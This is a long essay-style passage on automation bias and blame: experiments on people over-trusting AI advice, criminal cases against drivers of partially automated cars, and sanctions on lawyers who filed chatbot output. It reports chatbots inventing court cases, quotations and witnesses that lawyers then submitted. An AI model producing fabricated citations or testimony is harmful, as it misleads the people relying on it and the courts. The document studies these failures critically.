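Explaining an AI's reasons to users does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong answers more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In *AI Knows Best?*, wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as bare labels, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. According to research described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations help only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, a link to the exact paragraph of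 a court decision lets a lawyer check a claim in seconds, while a fluent explanation of why the decision is relevant adds claims without making them easier to check.

Other changes to the screen look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points.

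Withholding the AI's answer may also help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's two best candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who worked on smaller parts of the problem, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same pattern. But people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. A user who had distrusted the AI might therefore have made a different mistake, which matters when deciding whether over-reliance caused the harm.

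### Why a better system is harder to supervise

Suppose an AI system makes one error in every 1,000 outputs, at random. A reviewer will see an average of 999 correct outputs between errors, which takes about four working weeks if she reviews 50 a day. The gaps vary a lot. The chance of seeing no errors in n outputs is 0.999 to the power of n, so she has a 13.5% chance of going eight weeks, or 2,000 outputs, without an error.

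A person who checks a system's outputs learns only from the errors she notices. If the system makes one error per 1,000 outputs and she catches half of them, she will notice one error per 2,000 outputs. Unless somebody tells her about the others, she may conclude that the system makes half as many errors as it does. Checking also takes a lot of time. At one minute per output, she spends nearly 17 hours, on average, to reach each error, and almost every check will feel like a waste of time.

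*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to errors they see. 577 American adults saw an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so people did respond to errors, but five times as many errors lowered the average bid by only about a fifth. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. Bidding for a tool is very different from supervising one, but if people react this mildly to five failures in ten, a reviewer whose tool fails once in 1,000 outputs has little to make her wary, since she has a 99% chance of seeing no errors in her first ten.

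The laboratory experiments used far higher error rates than a hospital would knowingly accept. The AI was wrong in half of the cases in both ChatGPT trials and in 30% of the later mammograms. The experiments might therefore understate how inattentive people become when errors are rare. They might also overstate over-reliance, because no real patient depended on the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice.

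Gitau adds that as AI takes over the routine work, pathologists may examine fewer samples closely and gradually lose the skill they need to recognise when the AI is wrong. They would then become worse at catching its errors, however hard they tried.

A less accurate system isn't safer just because its reviewer catches more of its errors. If a system errs once in 1,000 outputs and its reviewer catches nothing, one error gets through. If another system errs 50 times in 1,000 and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors, five get through. Patients are much better off with the first system, but its reviewer missed every error, which will look very bad in court.

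### Does accountability make people check?

One argument for punishing over-reliance is that punishment will make other users more careful. The closest experimental evidence is about accountability, which in psychology means expecting to have to justify one's actions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people who were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-related errors. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only one other published study of accountability in people using automation. That study, by Shah and Bliss (2017), also reported fewer errors among accountable participants.

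Professional pilots were harder to influence. Mosier and colleagues made accountability demands on some of the pilots in their study, but these had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who felt accountable did perform better, however. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments, and threatening a careless pilot won't necessarily make him conscientious. Perhaps the demands had no significant effect because most of the pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. If so, people who already risk losing their licence may not respond much to an additional threat.

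Wilkins tested 40 people playing a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in the players' and partner's scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. These results are weak evidence about over-reliance because the game measured cooperation, not whether people caught the partner's mistakes, and people who think nobody is collecting data may simply try less hard.

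*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer a question or decline to. When they had access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, they almost stopped declining. Some even abandoned answers they knew, or could have worked out, for the AI's wrong ones. Giving people a stake in the outcome by rewarding accuracy reduced this over-reliance. They asked for advice less, declined somewhat more and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

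People in these experiments expected to explain themselves or to earn a little more money. None of them risked prison or losing a career. Fear of a penalty might have a stronger effect, but it also works differently, because the penalty usually depends on the outcome. Someone accountable for accuracy has a reason to get every decision right, while a reviewer who fears prosecution has to worry only about errors that hurt somebody and are traced to her. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong, one error in ten causes serious harm, and investigators trace half of those cases to the reviewer. Skipping a check then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting her into trouble, while doing the check always takes her a minute.

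Fear can also encourage people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, whether or not they think it is right. Researchers have used mock jurors to test whether following the AI or overruling it looks more defensible. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability mostly helps when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience's views. A doctor whose hospital has told her to follow the software does not meet the second condition, because she already knows what the hospital wants.

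The evidence therefore supports a more modest measure than prosecution. Every week, a hospital could pick a few signed-off scans and ask the radiologist to explain how she reached her conclusion, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The experiments tested something much closer to this than to a rare manslaughter trial. Threats of punishment probably work better on deliberate choices, such as whether to open a scan at all, than on lapses in concentration, which people can't avoid just by deciding to.

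### Is automation bias an excuse?

A defence lawyer could use these experiments to defend a radiologist who followed a wrong AI suggestion. If very experienced radiologists get more than half of their ratings wrong when the AI is wrong, she did what most of her colleagues would have done. It seems odd to say that she fell below the standard of a reasonable radiologist, and odder to call her conduct a "gross deviation" from that standard, as the *Model Penal Code* requires for criminal negligence.

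The defence could add that the hospital and the developer could have predicted this weakness too. The EU's AI Act even mentions automation bias by name. The hospital chose the system and decided how many scans she had to read in an hour. The developer designed the screen, and the traffic-light trial suggests that a different screen can lead to better decisions. It seems unfair to punish the person who was subject to the bias and ignore those who could easily have reduced it. Gitau considers it unresolved whether the clinician, the developer or the institution is responsible in such cases.

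The prosecution would reply that common behaviour can still be unreasonable. Many drivers glance at their phones, but doing so is still careless. Professionals are also trained for years and paid well because their judgement is supposed to be better than other people's, and a radiologist who only ever repeats the software's answer adds nothing to it. If sincere trust in a machine were a complete excuse, the people who checked least would often have the best defence. The experiments also show that people can resist an AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with the pathology experts, they usually kept to their own side of the 25% line, sometimes when they should have followed it.

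Professionals have to meet a higher standard, but the prosecution overestimates what training can do. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after twenty hours of training, though they might have done worse without it. People can't stay fully alert through 999 correct outputs in a row, however well they are paid.

Professionals can plan for automation bias. A radiologist who knows about it can read each scan before she looks at the software's result, take breaks, and object if the hospital wants her to sign off two hundred scans in an hour. The law already holds drowsy drivers responsible on similar grounds, because although they don't choose to fall asleep, they do choose to keep driving when they can feel themselves nodding off. This reasoning is fair only to people who have some control over how they work. A junior doctor who has to clear a queue at the hospital's pace, on a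 screen that shows the AI's answer first, deserves much less blame.

Automation bias should therefore be a good excuse for a radiologist who read thousands of scans properly and wrongly followed the software on one difficult image. It is a poor excuse for a lawyer who never looked up a case, because searching a database for it doesn't require weeks of constant attention. Dr Brown is closer to the lawyer, because she had only one number to read.

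The excuse should matter most in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to show more than an ordinary lapse. It should matter less in a civil claim, because the patient has lost just as much whether or not most radiologists would have made the same mistake. A licensing body has to protect future patients, so it might care more about whether the radiologist has changed how she reads scans than about how understandable her error was.

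## Drivers prosecuted after trusting driver-assistance systems

Drivers of cars that steer themselves must watch a machine that is nearly always right and step in when it is wrong, a task people did badly in the experiments on automation bias. If a driver fails to step in, someone outside the car may die. Prosecutors in at least four American states have charged drivers with some form of homicide after crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on or had been on shortly before.

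### What a Level 2 driver still has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed continuously, but the driver remains fully responsible for the driving, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise are all Level 2 systems. The driver may stop watching the road only at Level 3 and above, and at Level 3 must still take over when the car signals.

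A driver using a Level 2 system has to watch for both hazards and system failures. The failures are harder to anticipate because she may not know what the system can't do. Some systems, for example, have trouble detecting stationary vehicles. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, complained that carmakers tell drivers about this only in the owner's manual, according to the Associated Press article *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026). Many people never read the whole manual, so a warning there is weak evidence that a particular driver knew of the danger.

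The driver also has very little time to react. At 72 miles per hour a car covers about 106 feet per second, so someone who reads a text message for three seconds travels roughly the length of an American football field without seeing the road.

### How a car's data becomes evidence

A driver in a fatal crash may remember little of it or have a motive to give a false account, so investigators rely heavily on data. Most modern American cars have an event data recorder, or black box, which saves the speed, braking and accelerator position for the last few seconds before a crash. Information about the driver-assistance system is often in separate logs. Some cars also save images. After a fatal crash in Philadelphia in 2024, the NTSB had one image of the road per second for the final moments and a still from the camera that watched the driver.

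Police may be able to download a car's black box themselves, but other logs can be on the manufacturer's servers. Teslas have a "collision snapshot" system that sends crash data to the company, according to a lawyer quoted in ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). No federal rule specifies what a car must record about partial automation. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that critical information therefore remains inconsistent and unavailable to local police. The NTSB wants every new Level 2 car to record whether the system was available, whether it was on, which alerts it gave and which faults occurred.

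This leaves prosecutors and defendants partly dependent on a company that may be facing a lawsuit over the same crash. The company can also publish its version first, and an ordinary driver cannot check it. Four days after the crash in the Texas case described below, Tesla announced what its data showed. Federal investigators later confirmed the main point, but by then the driver had spent two weeks in jail.

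Even complete data can show only what the driver's hands and feet did, and sometimes roughly where she was looking. The NTSB found that Ford's camera system could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it, so a log without any alerts doesn't prove that she was paying attention. A log also can't record what she believed about the car, so prosecutors need other evidence of that, such as messages, internet searches or her statements to the police.

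### Rafaela Vasquez and the Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was trying to build a car that needed no driver, which is more ambitious than Level 2. But Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, had much the same job as a Level 2 driver. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

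According to the NTSB's investigation, Uber's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's engineers had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid false alarms. A warning sounded about 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to prevent it.

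Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down until just before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television talent show at the time. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Vasquez said she was only listening to the programme, and her lawyers argued that she was checking work messages. Checking messages would also have taken her eyes off the road, but if it was part of her job, more of the blame would belong to Uber. The company had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months earlier.

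A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, after prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means *recklessly* exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Oddly, she thereby admitted a worse state of mind than the original charge required. But endangerment does not require a death, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that she had caused one. They also avoided a trial in which her lawyers would have spent days on the software and on how Uber ran its tests.

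### Kevin Aziz Riad and Autopilot

Vasquez was a paid test operator, whereas Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, is believed to be the first American motorist to face felony charges over a crash in a partially automated car. On 29 December 2019 his Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, a Los Angeles suburb, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez died at the scene. Autopilot was on at the time, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*.

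The version of Autopilot that Tesla offered in 2019 could keep the car in its lane, hold a distance from the car in front and change lanes, but it did not stop for traffic lights. The system was therefore not malfunctioning when it drove through a red one. Aziz Riad was relying on it, perhaps without thinking, for something it had never been able to do. At a hearing in May 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that the sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel but that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. The hand was enough to satisfy Autopilot's check on the driver, which measured force on the wheel, but it is poor evidence that he was watching the road.

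Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He pleaded no contest, which allows a court to convict a defendant who neither admits nor disputes the charge. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but a judge sentenced him to probation in June 2023. That December, the court ordered him to pay the families just over $23,000, which a lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family called a very small part of their losses.

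Arthur Barens, who defended Aziz Riad, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Carrier Management that he was comfortable with probation because his client had not meant to do anything wrong. Lack of intent is a respectable argument about the sentence, though it is no defence to gross negligence. Lorena Ochoa, Alcazar Lopez's widow, thought probation was far too lenient and wanted harsher consequences for Tesla as well. The district attorney's office said only that the deal took account of all the evidence, so we cannot tell whether prosecutors thought probation was fair or feared that a jury would blame the car.

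Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said the law has to balance two correct arguments, that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle and that there was no evidence Aziz Riad intended to kill anyone. He added that Tesla's engineers arguably should know people will come to trust these systems too much.

### Dimple Patel and BlueCruise

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, two cars were stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit the rear car at 72 mph. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked or steered before the impact.

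State police said that the driver, Dimple Patel, was intoxicated. The charges against her include homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence and involuntary manslaughter, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged with ...*. Her lawyer did not immediately comment when police announced the charges, so her defence is unclear. The Associated Press reported that the case was still pending at the end of March 2026, with no trial date.

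The NTSB, whose job is to prevent crashes and not to decide guilt, determined that Patel failed to respond because of the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" BlueCruise. On this account, trust played a part because she felt able to look at her phone while the car drove.

Prosecutors can win without mentioning any of that. To convict her of homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, Pennsylvania law requires them to prove that she was driving drunk and that this caused the deaths. A conviction carries at least three years in prison for each person killed. Only the manslaughter charge requires recklessness or gross negligence, and driving drunk at 27 miles per hour over the limit would be strong evidence of that even in a car with no automation.

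Her best argument might be about causation, since the car also failed to brake. But another driver had swerved around the stopped cars moments earlier, which suggests that an alert driver could have avoided them. That driver then lost control and hit a barrier, so avoiding them was not easy. The NTSB also found that the Ford's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn her earlier or reduce the impact if she had been driving at the speed limit.

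### Michael Butler and the accelerator

The latest American case is also the hardest to classify. In June 2026, Michael Butler was delivering food for DoorDash in a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, when the car went straight through a junction where all traffic had to turn. It hit a house at more than 70 miles per hour, on a street with a limit of 30, and killed Martha Avila, who was at home with her family.

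Butler told the police that Full Self-Driving was on. He said he changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out", according to the affidavit that Reuters described. He said he had not felt ill, and tests found no alcohol or common street drugs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that Butler's account "makes no sense" because the system drives slowly through neighbourhoods.

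The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July supports Tesla's claim that Butler overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. It also states that he had Full Self-Driving engaged at the time of the crash. A driver can press the accelerator without switching the system off, as the Key Largo driver did while Autopilot was on. Proof of an override therefore doesn't rule out misplaced trust, since a driver might press the accelerator to go faster and still expect the car to steer or stop.

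On 1 July, prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, which in Texas requires recklessness. They allege, according to court documents reported by ABC7 Chicago, that he used the accelerator to roll through a stop sign and then floored it, reaching 73 miles per hour within six seconds without braking or trying to turn away. Investigators found no mechanical faults. They found searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" on his phone, and the car's data showed that he had used Full Self-Driving on several deliveries before the crash without problems.

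The searches could explain why an impatient delivery driver would hurry the car past a stop sign, but they are a much worse explanation for driving into a house at 73. If Butler lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, his actions in those last seconds may not have been voluntary. Prosecutors would then have to argue that he was already driving recklessly or had some warning that he might black out, as they would with a driver who fell asleep. If he was conscious and pressed the pedal on purpose, this is an ordinary reckless-driving case in a car that happened to have driver assistance.

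These are all still allegations. In mid-July Butler was in jail because he had not posted a $150,000 bond, and his next court date was 10 August, according to Covering Katy. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

### China's guiding case

China's highest court has gone further than any American court in saying who is responsible when a driver-assistance system is on. On 13 February 2026, the Supreme People's Court published the case of a man surnamed Wang from Zhejiang province. After drinking, Wang switched on his car's Level 2 system and used an illegally installed device that imitated a hand gripping the steering wheel to get around the monitoring. He then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near his destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. There was no accident, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules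 Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026).

A court in Zhejiang convicted Wang of dangerous driving in September 2025 and sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $580), according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). Drunk driving is a crime in China even if nobody is hurt, so the difficult question was whether a man asleep in the passenger seat was driving. The court held that he was. An assistance system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject", as quoted in The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*. A driver who turns the system on and evades its monitoring is fully responsible, even if he is not in the driver's seat.

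Chinese courts do not follow precedent as English and American courts do, but a guiding case comes close. The Supreme People's Court's judicial committee must approve each one. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* ranks guiding cases as the most persuasive in the Chinese system and quotes a former judge who calls them "de facto binding". A court deciding a case with similar basic facts and applicable law should refer to the guiding case's "Main Points of the Adjudication" in its decision.

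A judge in another province trying a drunk man found asleep in the passenger seat should therefore reach the same result. The case is less relevant to a sober driver who glances at a message and kills a cyclist, because the facts are different and so is the offence, which would require proof that the driver's fault caused the death. The court's broad statement that drivers remain responsible would probably still influence the judge, but it doesn't settle how careless a driver supervising the system must be to commit a crime.

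Local courts had been convicting such drivers anyway. A man in Wuhan fell asleep in the driver's seat with a blood alcohol level more than two and a half times the criminal limit, and received the same detention as Wang and a fine of 3,000 yuan, according to News18a. In another case, a man called Duan slept while his car drove over 100 kilometres and stopped in a motorway lane, which led to a collision that injured several people. He received the same detention and fine as Wang and also had to pay compensation, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported.

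### What makes the treatment harsher

Alcohol seems to affect how severely drivers are punished more than anything else. Wang was locked up for six weeks without hurting anyone, even though Aziz Riad got only probation for killing two people. Comparisons between countries are risky because drunk-driving laws differ so much, but the same pattern appears within the United States, where Patel faces at least six years in prison if convicted of both drunk-driving homicides. A drunk driver has committed a crime before the car makes any mistake, so prosecutors don't need to argue about how much trust in the system was reasonable.

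Eight days before Patel's crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 miles per hour and killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB again found over-reliance, but this time the Ford's driver had been distracted by the car's screen, and the Honda's driver had been impaired by alcohol. The Associated Press, reporting on both crashes two years later, mentioned charges only in Philadelphia. The Honda's driver may have been partly to blame, which would make any prosecution harder, so Patel's impairment is not the only possible reason for the difference.

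Defeating a safeguard should count heavily against a driver because it is strong evidence of what he knew. A driver who buys a device that imitates a hand on the wheel knows that the car is supposed to check for one. In the Chinese cases, though, using such a device does not seem to have lengthened the sentence. Wang received the same detention as the man in Wuhan, who had apparently only fallen asleep. The device mattered more in deciding that Wang was still the driver after he had changed seats.

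Among sober drivers, choosing to do something else, such as watching television, is worse than losing concentration, because a driver can decide against it. A lapse in concentration after an hour of watching a car drive well is closer to what happened to the students and doctors in the experiments on automation bias. Vasquez's case was mostly about the phone, which probably explains why prosecutors thought they could prove a crime. Aziz Riad's case is the closest to plain inattention, but his lapse lasted long enough for him to miss the end of a freeway and a red light, which is much worse than the few seconds an ordinary careless driver might lose. The same lapse on an empty road would probably have led only to a fine.

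### How many of these cases are about trust?

Of these drivers, only Vasquez and Aziz Riad were charged mainly because they had failed to supervise a machine. Prosecutors could win Patel's case without discussing how far a driver was entitled to rely on the system. In Wang's case, the system came up only because he argued, in effect, that it protected him from liability while he sat in the passenger seat, and the court rejected that argument. Butler's case may turn out to be the opposite of over-reliance, since someone who searches for complaints that Full Self-Driving is too timid has too little confidence in it, at least in its speed.

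The test is a bit too strict, because trust can also be why a drunk person drives at all. NTSB members worry that people under the influence seem to think driver assistance will help them drive. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), a man called Qiu in the Chinese city of Shaoxing decided not to hire a driver after drinking with friends because he believed his car's driver-assistance system would get him home safely. He fell asleep on an expressway, and the car stopped itself when he did not respond. Over-reliance explains his behaviour very well, but the court only had to convict him of drunk driving.

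Prosecutions are also rare compared with the number of serious crashes. The federal road-safety regulator has opened 46 special investigations into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology over the past decade, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal, according to Fortune (2026). In some of them, the driver died and could not be prosecuted. Even so, homicide charges are unusual for sober drivers who kill someone after trusting a Level 2 system too much.

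The two cases that did depend on the driver's trust in the system both ended in pleas, so no jury decided either. A plea doesn't bind other courts and rarely leads to an appeal that could clarify the law. Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. A defendant who faces seven years in prison has a strong reason to accept probation instead, even with a good defence. Prosecutors risk losing if the jury thinks the manufacturer should be on trial. A criminal jury can't divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer, as the civil jury did over the Key Largo crash.

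American courts have not settled when failing to supervise a Level 2 system becomes gross negligence. They also have not settled whether jurors should compare the driver to someone who watches the road constantly, as the manual requires, or to a typical careful driver after months of uneventful automated driving. Experts quoted by Carrier Management saw the charges against Aziz Riad as a warning to other drivers that they could be prosecuted. The warning was rather vague, because his case shows that running a red light at 74 mph can lead to charges, but not whether ten seconds of inattention would.

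Patel's trial, if there is one, is unlikely to answer these questions, because it will mainly be about the alcohol. Butler's will probably be about his foot on the accelerator and whether he was conscious. A case that could answer them would need a sober driver who had not picked up a phone or touched the accelerator, and a system that stayed on until the impact.

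## Lawyers punished for citations that AI invented

American courts have said little about when trusting a car becomes a crime, because the cases that depended on the driver's trust ended in pleas. Judges have said much more about lawyers who trusted a chatbot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material since 2023. Most concern people who represented themselves, but hundreds concern lawyers.

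There are so many of these incidents partly because the lawyer submits the evidence to the judge, who can punish the mistake. A judge doesn't need the police or a carmaker's data to find out that a cited case does not exist. These incidents are also the clearest examples of over-reliance, because looking up a case is quick and gives a definite answer.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

*Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, made the problem famous. Two lawyers represented a client with a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT to find some. Their filing cited at least six nonexistent decisions, with invented quotations, according to Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

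Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge, Kevin Castel, could find the cases, and Castel ordered the lawyers who had cited them to produce copies. As the High Court recounts in *Ayinde*, the lawyer responsible asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases instead of trying to locate them, and filed the results. Castel called the legal analysis in them "gibberish".

Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He imposed the fine for bad faith, not for trusting ChatGPT. He found "acts of conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court, and the lawyers had stood by the cases after their opponents and the court questioned them.

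Charlotin also lists a case from before *Mata*, in which a Brazilian electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023 for filing a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT. But *Mata* was the case that regulators put in their guidance, and after it lawyers could less easily claim that nobody had warned them.

### From the missing case to the regulator

A case usually begins when somebody looks up a citation and can't find it. In *Ayinde*, the council's solicitor did this. The High Court's judgment also dealt with *Al-Haroun*, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. In that claim, a judge's assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to that same judge.

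Invented quotations from real cases are harder to catch than invented cases, because checking that the cases exist does not reveal them. In March 2026, Justice Frederick Myers of the Ontario Superior Court received a written argument that cited real cases, with correct references, but quoted passages that were not in them. In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), he suggested that this might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations".

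The court then asks the lawyer to explain. In North America, the judge often issues an order to "show cause", which requires the lawyer to say why the court should not punish them. The explanation can matter as much as the original mistake. When English judges decide how to respond, they consider whether the lawyer gave an "immediate, full and truthful explanation", how much time and money other people wasted, and how the mistake affected the case.

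The trainee barrister in *Ayinde* handled this stage badly. When the council's solicitor asked about the five missing cases, she drafted a reply that called the errors "cosmetic" and refused to explain them. She then told a judge that she had taken one of the cases from her own list of authorities. He rejected this because a list of cases she had really found could not have included one that did not exist. By the next hearing she had deleted the list, and she said a senior colleague had advised her to.

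After hearing the explanation, the judge decides on a penalty and may refer the lawyer to their regulator. The High Court thinks a referral is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites a fake case. A regulator can interview people and demand records, which a judge cannot easily do while hearing somebody else's dispute. In *Kapahi*, Myers left it to the Law Society of Ontario to find out whether the quotations came from AI or from deliberate falsification (Hull & Hull, 2026).

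### Fines, suspensions and removal

Most of the financial penalties are small. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's records in October 2026 and counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 158 of these list a sum of more than a dollar, and the median is $3,000. The sums include fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which can be high if the other side has spent days searching for cases that don't exist.

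The largest American sum is $110,204.38, from orders in December 2025 and March 2026 in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 to the Law Society of Ontario in June 2026. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the most that any Canadian court or tribunal had ordered.

Some judges remove the lawyer from the case. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute after finding fictitious cases in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A judge can also end the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who did this and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who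 had uncovered the AI use. Ending a case is an awkward penalty because the client may not have known how the lawyer did the research.

In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. This was milder than a six-month loss of licence because they could still appear in other courts. Their firm must also certify its filings for the next two years. In November, the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

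Contempt of court is rarer. In *State v. Sandoval* (2026), the Supreme Court of New Mexico held a lawyer in direct contempt over a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT for a criminal appeal. The brief cited testimony from four witnesses who did not exist and attributed false testimony to three other people. He admitted that he had not checked the brief and had not told his client about its errors. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction and referred him to the state's disciplinary board, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). An invented witness is arguably worse than an invented case, because anyone can look up a case but only someone with the trial record can tell whether a witness testified.

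The heaviest professional penalty is removal from the register. In July 2026, England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal dealt for the first time with a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings, and it struck off Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer. Kumar had already pleaded guilty to employing one of his immigration clients, who he knew had no right to work in Britain, and his regulator had brought a disciplinary case over the conviction.

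Kumar represented himself and wrote his defence with AI. On 8 April 2026, the regulator told him that some of his citations were wrong and directed him to *Ayinde*. The next day he sent a correction, also written with AI, that contained new errors. Many of the cases were real, but he gave wrong references, quoted words that were not in them or relied on them for points they did not support.

In *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), the tribunal found that Kumar had acted without integrity, although nobody alleged that he had been dishonest and he described his conduct as "technological negligence". It rated his culpability as very high, mainly because he had repeated the AI errors after the regulator had explained them. It said it would have struck him off for either his conviction or the AI errors alone.

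This last statement is less certain than it sounds. The tribunal was removing Kumar anyway, so it did not have to end someone's career for careless use of AI alone. It also said that every case would depend on its own facts and that not every mistake is serious enough for discipline. A solicitor with a clean record who cites one fake case and apologises will probably keep her job.

### When a false citation becomes contempt

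An English court would probably not have held the New Mexico lawyer in contempt just for failing to check, because a lawyer there is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. In *Ayinde*, the High Court also described a more serious offence, perverting the course of justice, which requires deliberately putting false material before the court with the intent to interfere with the administration of justice.

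Perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The judges mentioned one barrister who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately arranging for somebody else to put a fake authority before a court, in a case that didn't involve AI. They expected such cases to be extremely rare. Somebody who over-relies on a chatbot doesn't intend to cite a fake authority, so this offence should hardly ever apply to them.

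The test for contempt is harder to apply. A lawyer who thinks "ChatGPT is usually right, so this case must exist" has an honest belief, even on weak grounds, but one who suspects that the case is fake and files it anyway does not. A lawyer who has no opinion and doesn't care whether the case exists arguably has no honest belief either. The first judge in *Ayinde* found that the trainee barrister did not care whether her cases existed, which puts her close to the threshold for contempt.

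The High Court did not rely on this finding. It saw only two possible explanations, either of which would be contempt. Either she had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and her signed statement denying it was untrue. In the second case the contempt would lie in the denial, so if she had admitted using AI straight away, the court would have had little reason to consider contempt.

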